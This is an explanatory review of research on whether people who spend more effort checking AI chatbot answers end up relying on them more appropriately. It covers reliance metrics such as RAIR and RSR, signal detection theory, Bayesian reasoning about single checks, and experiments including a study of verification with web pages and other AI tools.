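# Does Checking AI Output More Lead People to Rely on It Appropriately?

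## What do "checking effort" and "appropriate reliance" mean?

Appropriate reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) means accepting an AI system's advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Research on the subject comes mainly from human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computer systems, and has grown as people take advice on health, money, code and coursework from systems that still make mistakes. A common response is to tell users to check the answers. Checking effort is the observable work a person does to verify an answer, such as spending time, clicking, opening sources or asking follow-up questions. Researchers often treat this effort as a sign of careful use. Whether they are right depends on how checking affects the person's decision, so studies need to measure effort and decisions separately.

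Suppose Ruth and Daniel have both dropped the same model of phone in water, and each asks a chatbot whether the warranty covers the damage. The chatbot wrongly says that it does. Ruth spends ten minutes checking the answer. She opens the manufacturer's page on water resistance, reads a forum thread about an older model, asks the chatbot whether it is sure, and then accepts the answer. Daniel rejects it in twenty seconds because a repair shop turned down the same claim last year. Ruth was the more careful user by any measure of effort, but she ended up with the wrong answer.

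This case is weaker evidence in Daniel's favour than it seems. He may reject nearly everything a chatbot tells him, in which case he would have rejected a correct answer just as quickly. That would be scepticism, a general readiness to reject AI answers, right or wrong. Discrimination, the ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones, shows only over a run of cases in which the AI is sometimes right.

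### Reliance and trust

Reliance is acting on an AI's advice, whatever one feels about the AI. Accepting wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. A person can have either one without the other. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still conclude that the advice is the best option available, or may trust the adviser in general but turn down a particular recommendation.

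Questionnaires about reliance are a weak substitute for observing what people do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared participants' self-reported reliance on an AI system with how often they followed its recommendations. People who reported relying on the system more tended to follow it more often (a correlation of 0.425), but the self-reports accounted for only about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour.

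Researchers do not fully agree on what makes reliance appropriate. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) define it as relying on the system where it is accurate or, more precisely, where it is more accurate than humans. Some earlier automation researchers judged reliance by overall performance. On that view, if a machine is right 99 percent of the time and a person 50 percent, always following the machine is appropriate, even though the person will accept all of its errors. Schemmer and colleagues use "appropriate reliance" only when the person with the AI outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone, and they use "appropriateness of reliance" for the case-by-case scores.

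The case-by-case sense of appropriate reliance is the useful one for a question about checking, because a person checks one answer at a time. Overreliance in this sense doesn't imply blame. Someone who follows a very accurate system without checking may be acting sensibly, but still overrelies each time the system is wrong.

### First answer, advice, final answer

Most experiments use a design called the judge-advisor system, which comes from research on human advice. The "judge" is the person who decides, and the "advisor" is the source of the advice, here the AI. The judge answers the question alone, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer.

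The first answer is there to separate influence from coincidence. If a doctor and an AI system both diagnose pneumonia, the match does not reveal whether the doctor followed the system or would have said pneumonia anyway. With a first answer on record, researchers can look at the cases where the two disagreed and see which way the person went. Schemmer and colleagues built two ratios on those cases:

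RAIR = (first answer wrong, AI right, final answer right) ÷ (first answer wrong, AI right)

RSR = (first answer right, AI wrong, final answer right) ÷ (first answer right, AI wrong)

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person ends up right. RSR stands for relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person ends up right. Both run from 0 to 1. Take an invented person who disagrees with an AI in 40 cases:

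| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Accepts right advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Overrules wrong advice |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance |

RAIR is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.80, and RSR is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.40. (Because RSR is based on only ten cases, a single decision changes it by 0.1.) The person ends with 28 right answers out of 40. Working alone, the person would have had 10, so the advice helped a great deal, but the AI alone would have had 30. The person avoided four of the AI's errors but rejected six of its correct answers, so the pair did slightly worse than the AI alone and fails the stricter standard that Schemmer and colleagues set.

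RAIR and RSR need to be read together, because a person who accepts everything scores a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and a person who rejects everything scores the reverse. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations that included examples raised RAIR by somewhere between 0.3 and 32.9 percent, compared with explanations that only pointed to features of the case. They also lowered RSR by somewhere between 1.0 and 24.6 percent, compared with no explanation. The intervals are wide, but reporting RAIR alone would have made the explanations with examples look like an improvement.

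One way to interpret the pair is to compare how often the person follows the AI when it is right and when it is wrong. In the invented example, those rates are 80 and 60 percent. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) divides the first rate by the second, which gives about 1.33 here. A person who followed right and wrong advice equally often would score 1, regardless of how much they trusted the AI.

The same comparison suggests a different reading of the experiment in which Schemmer and colleagues introduced the ratios. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, 16 reviews each, with advice from a model that was right on half of the selected reviews. Participants who saw only the advice had a RAIR of 30 percent and an RSR of 72 percent. The task had only two possible answers, so anyone who abandoned a right first answer must have switched to the AI's. These participants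 therefore switched to the AI in about 30 percent of the disagreements where it was right and in about 28 percent of those where it was wrong. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants seem to have mostly kept their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong. The gap was modest in the group that also saw which words had driven the model's verdict, at 39 and 31 percent.

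### What the two ratios leave out

RAIR and RSR omit every case in which the person's first answer matches the AI's advice. Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons. If the person then keeps that answer, nobody can tell whether they relied on the AI or on their own judgment. If they drop it even though the AI has just confirmed it, it is doubtful whether that should be called reliance.

Both reasons are sound for measuring reliance, but the omission is a problem for studying checking. When a person and an AI make the same mistake, no disagreement prompts a second look, and a check that uncovers the mistake is very valuable, but RSR doesn't count it. The ratios also leave out cases where both are right and further checking leads the person to switch to a wrong answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, drawing on earlier work, notes that agreement with an AI's conclusion can reduce scrutiny of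 its reasoning, so people may well check least when they and the AI agree.

An older scoring method does include them. It ignores the first answer and counts every acceptance of wrong advice as overreliance and every rejection of right advice as underreliance. Its drawback is that someone who would have been wrong anyway counts as having overrelied. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used the older method, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two assessed whether the AI's influence on the decision did good or harm. Twenty of the 22 recorded a first answer in at least part of the study.

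Even "overreliance" can be calculated in different ways. One formula listed by Raees and Papangelis divides the number of times people gave up a right answer for wrong advice by the number of times they initially disagreed with the AI. In the invented example, that is 6 out of 40, or 15 percent. Dividing the same six mistakes by only the cases where the person was initially right and the AI was wrong gives 60 percent. Readers need to check the denominators before comparing rates from two papers.

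A score that pools right and wrong advice will also rise when people follow the AI more in general, as long as the AI is right more often than it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants corrected it about as often with explanations (37.7 percent) as without (40.0 percent), and the paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

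People who use a chatbot in ordinary settings usually don't give an answer of their own before they see its advice. In *Do Students Rely on AI?*, Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied 315 conversations from autumn 2023 in which university students used ChatGPT-4, now an old model, on science, mathematics and economics quizzes. Because many students who ask for quiz help have no answer yet to compare with the advice, they coded whether the chatbot was correct, whether it addressed the student's question, whether the student followed it, and whether the submitted answer was right. This coding records the outcome but cannot show what the student would have done alone.

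Reliance is also hard to measure in long exchanges, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) explain in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. Over a dozen turns, a user who drafts a report with a chatbot may keep its outline, reject one of its figures and rephrase a passage. There is no single moment when the user accepts the output, and the text may be partly right. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring how much of the output survives in the user's final version, or whether the user reached the goal, though neither gives the clear count of right and wrong that a quiz does.

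Asking people for a first answer may change how they check the AI's advice. People who have already worked through a problem are more prepared to assess the advice, but they may also be attached to their first answer. Schemmer and colleagues suspect that this anchoring contributed to the low RAIR in their experiment. Because asking for a first answer may change behaviour, they call their measure an approximation of real behaviour. Asking for one can even serve as an intervention against overreliance.

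### Measures of checking effort

Time is the easiest measure to collect, but the interval between two logged events can include much more than checking. Zheng and colleagues logged interaction time, from the student's first prompt to the chatbot's last reply (180 seconds on average), and answer time, from that last reply to the submission of an answer (123 seconds). Both varied enormously between conversations. Students spent some of this time reading and typing, and some of it may have been due to slow connections, which Zheng and colleagues mention as a problem in their sessions. Longer time on the task predicted that a student would follow the chatbot, but this finding did not separate following good advice from following bad advice. A long session may mean that the student checked carefully or that they relied on the chatbot more.

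A click shows that someone operated a control, for instance to expand an explanation, but it also matters what the control reveals. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who made more use of the AI's explanations reported relying on the system more, while people who made more use of the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. A single total would combine two behaviours that had opposite associations with reported reliance.

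Counting the pages or sources a person opens comes closer to measuring verification in the everyday sense, and Ibrahim and colleagues recommend tracking these counts when people use chatbots to find information. But a log of opened documents doesn't show whether the person read the relevant passage, and it misses checks made elsewhere, such as calling a colleague or looking in a book. Ruth would score two sources, while Daniel would score none because he drew on his own memory.

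A follow-up question shows that the exchange continued, but it may ask for more of an answer rather than challenge it. Zheng and colleagues used an automatic classifier to sort the students' messages by the kind of thinking involved. Of 685 messages, it classified 9 as evaluating something, 268 as understanding and 237 as remembering. The classifier is a rough tool, and a request to explain a step can work as a check. Still, a simple count of those students' questions would mostly have measured requests for help. Unlike consulting another source, a follow-up also goes back to the system that made the error.

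Self-reports cover checks that logs can't record, such as those made from memory or away from the screen. But they depend on what people remember doing and are willing to say they did. Self-reported reliance matches actual reliance only loosely, and there is little reason to expect self-reported checking to be much more accurate.

Experiments seldom connect any of these measures to the outcome. Raees and Papangelis conclude that studies often do not relate engagement, skill or expertise to their metrics of appropriate reliance, and that studies which add features to increase engagement barely measure how people engage with those features. This gap does not show that effort and outcome are unrelated, but it does mean that using effort as a stand-in for good reliance often rests on assumption. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that little verification combined with heavy reliance may signal overreliance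 even when the usual metrics look fine. This is a reasonable warning sign, since a person who never checks will accept the next error too, but a person who checks a lot may still miss it. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose tracking verification in experiments with seeded errors, which are mistakes that researchers plant in AI output to see who catches them. That design would measure effort and outcome together.

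### From effort to a correct decision

For checking to correct a wrong answer, four things have to happen in order:

1. The person makes a check.
2. The check reaches evidence that bears on the answer.
3. The person notices the error.
4. The person changes the decision, and changes it to the right one.

Ruth completed step one three times but failed at step two, because neither page she opened contained her phone's warranty terms and the chatbot's reassurance was not independent evidence. Even if she had opened the warranty, she could have skimmed past the exclusion for liquids, or noticed it and still believed the chatbot.

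A person who checks every answer may still correct only about half of the wrong ones. This would happen if each of the three later steps succeeded 80% of the time once the step before it had succeeded (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51). More effort can help this person only by improving one of those three steps, for example when extra minutes lead to a better source. Time and clicks mostly measure step one. Researchers can use a log of sources to assess step two if they know which page holds the answer. They usually can't observe step three unless they ask people to mark what they think is wrong, and the final answer shows only whether the whole sequence worked.

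A check succeeds if the person then rejects or corrects a wrong answer, or keeps a right one. Effort put into checking can also fail when the AI is right. For example, a person may find an outdated page and drop a correct answer because of it, which is underreliance.

Step four is easy to overlook, but people who have the right information don't always use it correctly. In 66 of the 315 conversations that Zheng and colleagues coded, about 21 percent, the chatbot gave correct and relevant guidance, the student followed it, and the submitted answer was still wrong. In another 65, the student followed correct guidance to a correct answer. A language model assigned the codes for the chatbot's and students' behaviour, and its codes matched those of human coders more than 85 percent of the time. One student asked for the formula that relates heat to entropy and received the right one, heat divided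 by temperature. The student then divided 100 by 20 instead of by 293, apparently leaving the temperature in Celsius instead of converting it to kelvin.

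## When should more checking improve reliance?

Checking improves a person's decisions only if it leads them to drop more wrong answers than right ones. How hard that is depends on how often the AI is right to begin with. Take a run of questions with two possible answers, so that rejecting the AI's answer means choosing the other one. The AI is right with probability p. After checking, the person rejects a share h of its wrong answers and a share f of its right answers. Their final accuracy is

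accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)h

The term p(1 − f) covers the right answers they keep, and (1 − p)h covers the wrong answers they correct. A person who accepts everything scores p. Checking beats that if the corrected errors, (1 − p)h, outnumber the right answers thrown away, pf. Rearranged, the condition is

h/f > p/(1 − p)

Suppose Nadia and Paul both check an AI's answers, and Paul spends longer on each one.

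| Person | AI accuracy (p) | h | f | h/f | Ratio needed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 75% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 3 | 77.5% |
| Paul | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 3 | 71.25% |
| Nadia | 95% | 0.40 | 0.10 | 4 | 19 | 87.5% |

With the AI that is right 75 percent of the time, Paul catches 15 of every 25 errors and Nadia catches 10. But Paul also rejects almost 19 of every 75 right answers, so he would have done better not to check at all. A study that counted only the errors caught would rank him above Nadia.

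Nadia's habits do more harm than good when she moves to the 95 percent AI. In 1,000 answers, she now corrects 20 errors and spoils 95 right answers. The condition is met when more than half of the answers a person rejects are wrong, which is much harder to achieve when wrong answers are rare. She could guard against this by rejecting answers less often as the AI improves, if she knew how accurate it was.

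The two-option setting makes checking look more effective than it would be on an open question, because rejecting a wrong answer automatically produces the right one. On an open question, the person still has to find a replacement. If the replacement is right only half the time, the ratio needed doubles, from 3 to 6 for the AI that is right 75 percent of the time. The model also compares checking with accepting every answer, which is a poor baseline when the AI is bad. If the AI is right only 40 percent of the time, the ratio needed falls below 1, and even rejecting answers at random helps.

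### Discrimination and scepticism

Paul catches more errors than Nadia, but he is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions made on noisy evidence, can describe this difference. It treats how well a person can tell two states of the world apart as separate from how readily they give one response or the other (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed applying the theory to people who oversee AI.

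Applied to checking, the theory runs as follows. After a check, each answer seems more or less doubtful. Wrong answers seem more doubtful on average, but the two groups overlap, because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The person sets a threshold and rejects every answer that seems more doubtful than that. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups. Scepticism is a low threshold, which catches more wrong answers and discards more right ones. The standard measures are

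d′ = Z(h) − Z(f)

c = −½[Z(h) + Z(f)]

where Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means a greater readiness to reject.

Nadia's d′ is 1.03 and Paul's is 0.93, so they discriminate about equally well. Their thresholds differ much more, at 0.77 and 0.21. If Nadia lowered hers until she caught 60 percent of the errors, as Paul does, she would also reject about 22 percent of the right answers, and her accuracy would fall to about 73.6 percent. Her present threshold is close to the best one for her. The ideal threshold would bring her to about 78 percent, whereas someone with a d′ of 2 could reach 87 percent. With the 95 percent AI, even the ideal threshold would gain Nadia less than one extra right answer in a thousand. (These figures assume that doubt is normally distributed, with the same spread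 for right and wrong answers.)

Percent correct mixes how well people tell two kinds of item apart with how readily they say yes. Wixted compares two people taking a memory test, who must say whether they have seen each face before. One recognises 84 percent of the old faces and wrongly claims to recognise 16 percent of the new ones. The other recognises 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to recognise half of the new ones. They score 84 and 74 percent, yet they tell old faces from new ones about equally well, with a d′ of about 2 each. Wixted also warns against testing people on only one kind of item, which he describes as a surprisingly common mistake. An experiment in which the AI is always wrong has this flaw, since a person who rejects everything gets a perfect score.

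RAIR and RSR avoid that flaw when researchers read them together. On two-option questions, RSR is h and RAIR is 1 − f, both calculated only over cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Scepticism raises both h and f, so RSR rises and RAIR falls, whereas better discrimination can raise both RSR and RAIR. The invented person in the earlier table had an h of 0.4 and an f of 0.2, a ratio of 2. Because the AI was right in 30 of their 40 disagreements, they needed a ratio above 3 to do better than the AI alone, so they did worse. The hotel-review participants who saw only the advice were close to purely sceptical, since they kept most of their first answers whether the AI was right or wrong.

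An interface can shift people's decision threshold without visibly changing their discrimination. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some saw recommendations from an AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and some had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. People who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present. Neither accuracy nor d′, a measure of discrimination, differed significantly between the groups. People who explored the evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw a bare recommendation, with no clear gain in accuracy.

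The shift that Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias" may be partly sensible. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) models a person who works with an automated classifier, and finds that the best strategy is to use a lower threshold when the system reports a signal and a higher one when it doesn't, because the system's output is evidence. Benk and Miller's average threshold doesn't show whether their participants used two thresholds in this way. Their d′ also measures sensitivity to the theme rather than to the AI's correctness, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about h and f.

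Discrimination depends on the situation as well as the person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists conditions for spotting problems, including whether the relevant cues are accessible and whether the overseer can notice them. An overseer who never sees the relevant evidence can adjust their threshold for accepting output but will have little basis for telling correct output from incorrect output.

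### When the two mistakes have different costs

Accuracy treats accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one as equally bad, which they often aren't. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, describe a more general calculation that attaches a separate payoff to each of the four possible outcomes and weights it by how often that outcome occurs. For a person checking an AI, it reduces to one extra number. If accepting a wrong answer is K times as costly as rejecting a right one, checking beats accepting everything when

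h/f > p/(1 − p) × 1/K

Paul's ratio of 2.4 makes his checking worthwhile with the 75 percent AI once K exceeds 1.25. Once K exceeds 2.25, he does better than Nadia, because the five extra errors he catches outweigh the about 11 extra right answers he rejects. Nadia's checking becomes worthwhile with the 95 percent AI once K exceeds 4.75.

If an app identifies a wild mushroom as edible, accepting a wrong answer could be fatal, while rejecting a right one means missing a meal. It is then reasonable to reject most of the right answers to catch one more error. But K can also be less than 1. When an AI warns a doctor about a dangerous drug interaction, dismissing a correct warning may be far worse than heeding a false one, and general advice to be sceptical of AI would do harm. People may not reliably adjust for these differences on their own. Lynn and colleagues report that participants in signal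 detection experiments don't easily adapt their thresholds to the payoffs.

### What a single check is worth

Bayes' rule describes how far the result of one check should change a person's belief:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the check that the answer is wrong, and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the check's result if the answer is wrong, divided by the probability of that result if the answer is right. The ratio h/f is also a likelihood ratio, and it measures how strongly a person's rejection indicates an error.

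Returning to Ruth's wet phone, suppose (with invented probabilities) that her chatbot is right about warranties 75 percent of the time, so the prior odds of an error are 1 to 3. She opens the warranty and finds that it excludes liquid damage. She would find this 90 percent of the time if the chatbot were wrong, and 3 percent of the time if it were right, perhaps because she had opened the terms for another model. The likelihood ratio is 30, so the odds of an error become 10 to 1 and its probability rises from 25 to 91 percent.

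Asking the chatbot whether it is sure does much less. If it answers yes 95 percent of the time when it is right and 90 percent when it is wrong, a yes lowers the probability of an error from 25 to 24 percent. Asking again adds even less, because the same system is likely to repeat its answer whether or not it is right.

Spending more time on checking matters only if it leads to a more diagnostic check, meaning one whose result differs depending on whether the answer is right or wrong. A check that would come out the same either way should not change a person's confidence in the answer, however long it took. Confirming one claim in a long answer may reveal little about the others. A diagnostic check can mislead in a particular case, but over many cases it moves confidence in the right direction.

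The chatbot's usual accuracy matters too. If Ruth's chatbot were right 95 percent of the time, the same discovery in the warranty would raise the probability of an error to only about 61 percent. She should reject the answer, but she would have good reason to make sure she was reading the right document.

A person's own first answer can serve as a quick check. Suppose someone is right 70 percent of the time on two-option questions, the AI is right 95 percent of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The person will disagree with 70 percent of the AI's wrong answers and 30 percent of its right ones. If they investigate only the disagreements, the ratio needed for further checking falls from 19 to about 8, but they never investigate the 30 percent of AI errors that they share.

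### Why people check some answers and skip others

Even a very diagnostic check takes time and effort. Suppose Nadia could catch 40 percent of the errors made by the AI that is right 95 percent of the time, without ever rejecting a right answer. She would catch one error in every 50 checks. At five minutes per check, each error caught would take her more than four hours. That may be reasonable when she is checking the dose of a medicine but excessive when she is checking the plot of a film.

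Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people make roughly this kind of trade-off, often without being aware of it. In their account, a person can either engage with the task, by solving it alone or verifying the AI's answer, or rely on the AI. Engaging takes time and mental effort but improves the chance of being right. People engage when the benefit seems worth the effort, so the researchers see overreliance as a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable result of cognitive bias. They point out, for example, that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

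They tested the account in five studies in which 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When people saw only the AI's answer, they accepted more wrong answers in harder mazes, where verifying took more work. They accepted fewer when a correct answer earned more money or when explanations made the AI's errors easier to see. These results support the claim that people respond to effort and rewards. But the studies defined overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, which is 1 − h. That share could fall because people discriminated better or because they became more sceptical, and f is needed to tell which.

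The account predicts when people will check, based on the time and effort they think it will take and the benefit they expect, but they may still choose a poor check. Asking a chatbot whether it is sure is attractive because it takes only a few seconds, but it is nearly useless. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle AI errors, therefore separates attempted verification from successful verification. It suggests that source citations make answers easier to verify, while general warnings that an AI can make mistakes have weak and mixed effects. On this account, a plausible reason is that a general warning makes no answer easier to verify and applies equally to right and wrong answers.

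### Following the AI too often, or in the wrong cases

A person can lose accuracy by following the AI too often or too rarely, or by following it the right number of times but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to measure these two losses separately. It defines a person's reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the AI, and it compares the person's score with three other scores. The table again uses the invented person with 40 disagreements, and it assumes that the cases contain enough information for an ideal decision-maker to get all 40 right.

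| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| B | What the person achieved | 28 |
| R₀ | The better of always following the AI and always keeping the first answer | 30 |
| R | An ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers | 40 |
| Rₘ | An ideal decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as the person did | 40 |

The two losses are

reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

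The person followed the AI in 30 of the 40 disagreements, and the AI was right in 30, so they relied on it the right amount and their reliance loss is 0. But six of the answers they followed were wrong and six of those they rejected were right, which gives a discrimination loss of 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. Telling this person to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not address that loss. A second person might follow the AI only 20 times, always when it is right. They get 10 of the disagreements wrong, but all of their loss is reliance loss, so they would benefit from trusting the AI more.

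Guo and colleagues applied the method to data from earlier experiments. In one, Bansal and colleagues gave people AI help with law school admission questions. They suspected that explanations hadn't improved results because they made people rely on the AI too much. The reanalysis found that participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but that this hurt their results very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In another experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, participants who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's followed it at a better rate (a lower reliance loss) but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it (a higher discrimination loss).

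The framework also conflicts with the case-by-case definition of appropriate reliance. If the AI is more likely than the person to be right, Guo and colleagues would count following it as a good decision even when its answer turns out to be wrong. They use "over-reliance" to mean following the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker would. This approach is fairer to the person, but it requires estimating what an ideal decision-maker could have achieved, which is difficult when nearly every case is a unique text. Their main estimate effectively gives the ideal decision-maker the benefit of hindsight, although they report that a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusions.

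The method assumes that the final decision is either the person's first answer or the AI's, so it doesn't suit a drafted report or a numerical estimate that falls between the two. A high discrimination loss also doesn't show whether the person misjudged when the AI was likely to be right or when they themselves were.

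## Do people who check more rely on AI better?

In an experiment that tests this question fairly directly, people who opened more ordinary web pages to check a chatbot were no more likely to reach the right answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot was wrong on three of them, chosen at random. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button that opened a web search, or use any other source. They had agreed to install a browser extension that logged the pages they visited. Yazan and colleagues sorted these pages into AI sources, such as other chatbots and AI-written search summaries, and ordinary web pages. They tested whether the number a person opened for a question predicted whether their final answer was right.

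### Pages, AI sources and messages

Each number below is the change in the log-odds of a correct final answer when a measure of effort rises by one standard deviation (nearly three ordinary pages or nearly two AI sources). P-values are in brackets.

| Effort on a question | All answers | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages opened | −0.03 (.663) | −0.14 (.430) | 0.08 (.585) |
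| AI sources opened | 0.20 (.008) | 0.53 (.019) | 0.11 (.329) |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 0.20 (.006) | 0.17 (.280) | 0.22 (.112) |

For someone with a 50 percent chance of being right, a coefficient of 0.20 means a rise to 55 percent, 0.53 means a rise to 63 percent, and −0.03 means a drop to just over 49 percent.

When the chatbot was wrong, the result for ordinary pages is less conclusive than it looks, because the standard error is 0.14 and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.19 to 0.35. A person starting with an even chance of answering correctly could end up anywhere between 45 and 59 percent. That rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. Opening more ordinary pages also didn't make people significantly less likely to agree with the chatbot's wrong answer (0.11, p = .499), so they weren't rejecting the error and then picking another wrong answer.

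Consulting a second AI was significantly associated with accepting the chatbot's answers when they were right (0.53), but not with catching its errors (0.11). The difference between these estimates is uncertain. A rough calculation from their standard errors, treating the estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about .10 for the difference. This evidence is too weak to conclude that a second AI helps people accept good answers but doesn't help them catch bad ones.

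Both estimates for AI sources at least have the same sign, as they would if these sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Trust in chatbots, by contrast, predicted more right answers when the chatbot was right (0.54) and fewer when it was wrong (−0.37), and over all answers the two nearly cancelled out (0.06). People who thought a question was hard for the chatbot did much worse when it was right (−1.55) and much better when it was wrong (0.91). Opposite signs like these are what a change in general scepticism would produce. If a study had included only wrong chatbot answers, distrust would have looked like good judgment.

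### Why the web pages may not have helped

The questions were unusually hard to settle by searching. Yazan and colleagues chose ones where sources conflict or a small detail in the wording changes the answer, and they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer. One question asked which country has the most forest per person. The chatbot's wrong answer was French Guiana, which has the most but is a French territory, not a country. The right answer at the time was Suriname. Anyone who opened a ranking that included territories would have found French Guiana at the top.

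Another question asked which South American country comes second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. The right answer was Colombia. The chatbot answered Venezuela, and the Wikipedia entry on megadiverse countries also put Venezuela ahead of Colombia. Opening that page would have counted as checking by any behavioural measure, but it would have supported the chatbot's error. On questions like these, a web page has a likelihood ratio that is close to 1 or even favours the wrong answer.

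Yazan and colleagues attribute the result more to the participants, suggesting that people anchored on the chatbot's answer because it came first and treated a single agreeing source as enough. That may be true, but there is no way to confirm it from the log, because the extension recorded which page was open and not what the person read there. The design of the questions is enough to explain the result. It also limits how far the result generalizes. Ruth's warranty question could be checked against one authoritative document, and an experiment using questions like hers could easily find that opening pages helps.

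The statistical model may also underestimate the benefit of checking. It controls for how hard participants thought each question was for the chatbot, but they gave that rating after answering, so any checking could have influenced it. For example, someone might open a page that contradicts the chatbot, pick the right answer, and then rate the question as hard for the chatbot. Controlling for that rating could remove the page's effect from the estimate. The same problem affects the confidence ratings, which participants also gave after each answer.

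The choice of participants also matters. Yazan and colleagues began with 231 people and excluded some, including people who had agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished the survey in under five minutes. This is a common precaution against careless participants, but it also removes people who made little effort and accepted every error, so it would tend to weaken any link between effort and catching errors.

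Because the chatbot's answer was visible from the start, the experiment has no first answers, and RAIR and RSR can't be calculated from it.

### Comparing people and comparing questions

The association between AI sources and accuracy could arise because people who often consult other AI tools do better than people who rarely do, or because the same person does better on the questions where they consult more of them. To separate these explanations, Yazan and colleagues replaced each count with two numbers: the person's average over the six questions, and how far the person was above or below that average on a given question.

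Suppose Elena opens two AI sources per question on average and Omar opens none. The between-person estimate compares Elena's results with Omar's. The within-person estimate compares Elena's results on questions where she opened four AI sources with her results on questions where she opened none. Omar contributes nothing to the within-person estimate because his effort never changes.

| Effort | Between people | Within a person |
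|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web pages opened | 0.00 (.969) | −0.03 (.683) |
| AI sources opened | 0.29 (below .001) | 0.00 (.978) |
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 0.13 (.082) | 0.15 (.037) |

People who opened more AI sources, like Elena, got more answers right than people who opened fewer, like Omar. But Elena did no better on the questions where she opened more AI sources than usual. If each extra source raised the chance of a right answer, she should have done better on those questions.

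The number of AI sources therefore seems to reflect differences between people more than it causes accuracy. People who use several AI tools may be more motivated, or better at telling which source to believe. Yazan and colleagues still conclude that verifying with other AI tools can be an alternative to relying on web search alone. Their data are consistent with that advice, but they don't show that Omar would improve if he followed it. The split also combines questions where the chatbot was right with those where it was wrong, so the between-person result isn't evidence that Elena catches more errors.

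The within-person estimate could miss a real benefit from opening more sources. People may open more when a question is hard or an answer seems doubtful, and they are more likely to get those questions wrong. The estimate also comes from only 41 percent of participants, because the other 59 percent opened no AI source on any question.

Messages to the chatbot are the exception, since people did slightly better on questions where they sent more messages than they usually did. Of the three within-person estimates, only this one is significant (p = .037), and it combines right and wrong answers. People sent no messages on more than three-quarters of the questions. The result is a reason to test follow-up questions properly, but it is weak evidence that they help.

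### Who checked, and which answers they checked

Most people's checking habits hardly changed from question to question. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened at least one ordinary web page for every question, 63 opened none for any question, and 54 were in between. But 115 said they checked when certain conditions were met, for instance when an answer sounded wrong. The two counts don't measure quite the same thing, since someone could also check with another chatbot, but many people seem to have described a more flexible habit than the log recorded.

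Participants also checked right and wrong answers about equally often. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they opened an ordinary page (0.02, p = .922), opened an AI source (−0.13, p = .592) or sent a message (−0.20, p = .408). This isn't surprising, because they knew little about the topics. Their average familiarity with each one was around 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, so few can have had their own answer to compare with the chatbot's. Any improvement therefore had to come from what people found when they checked.

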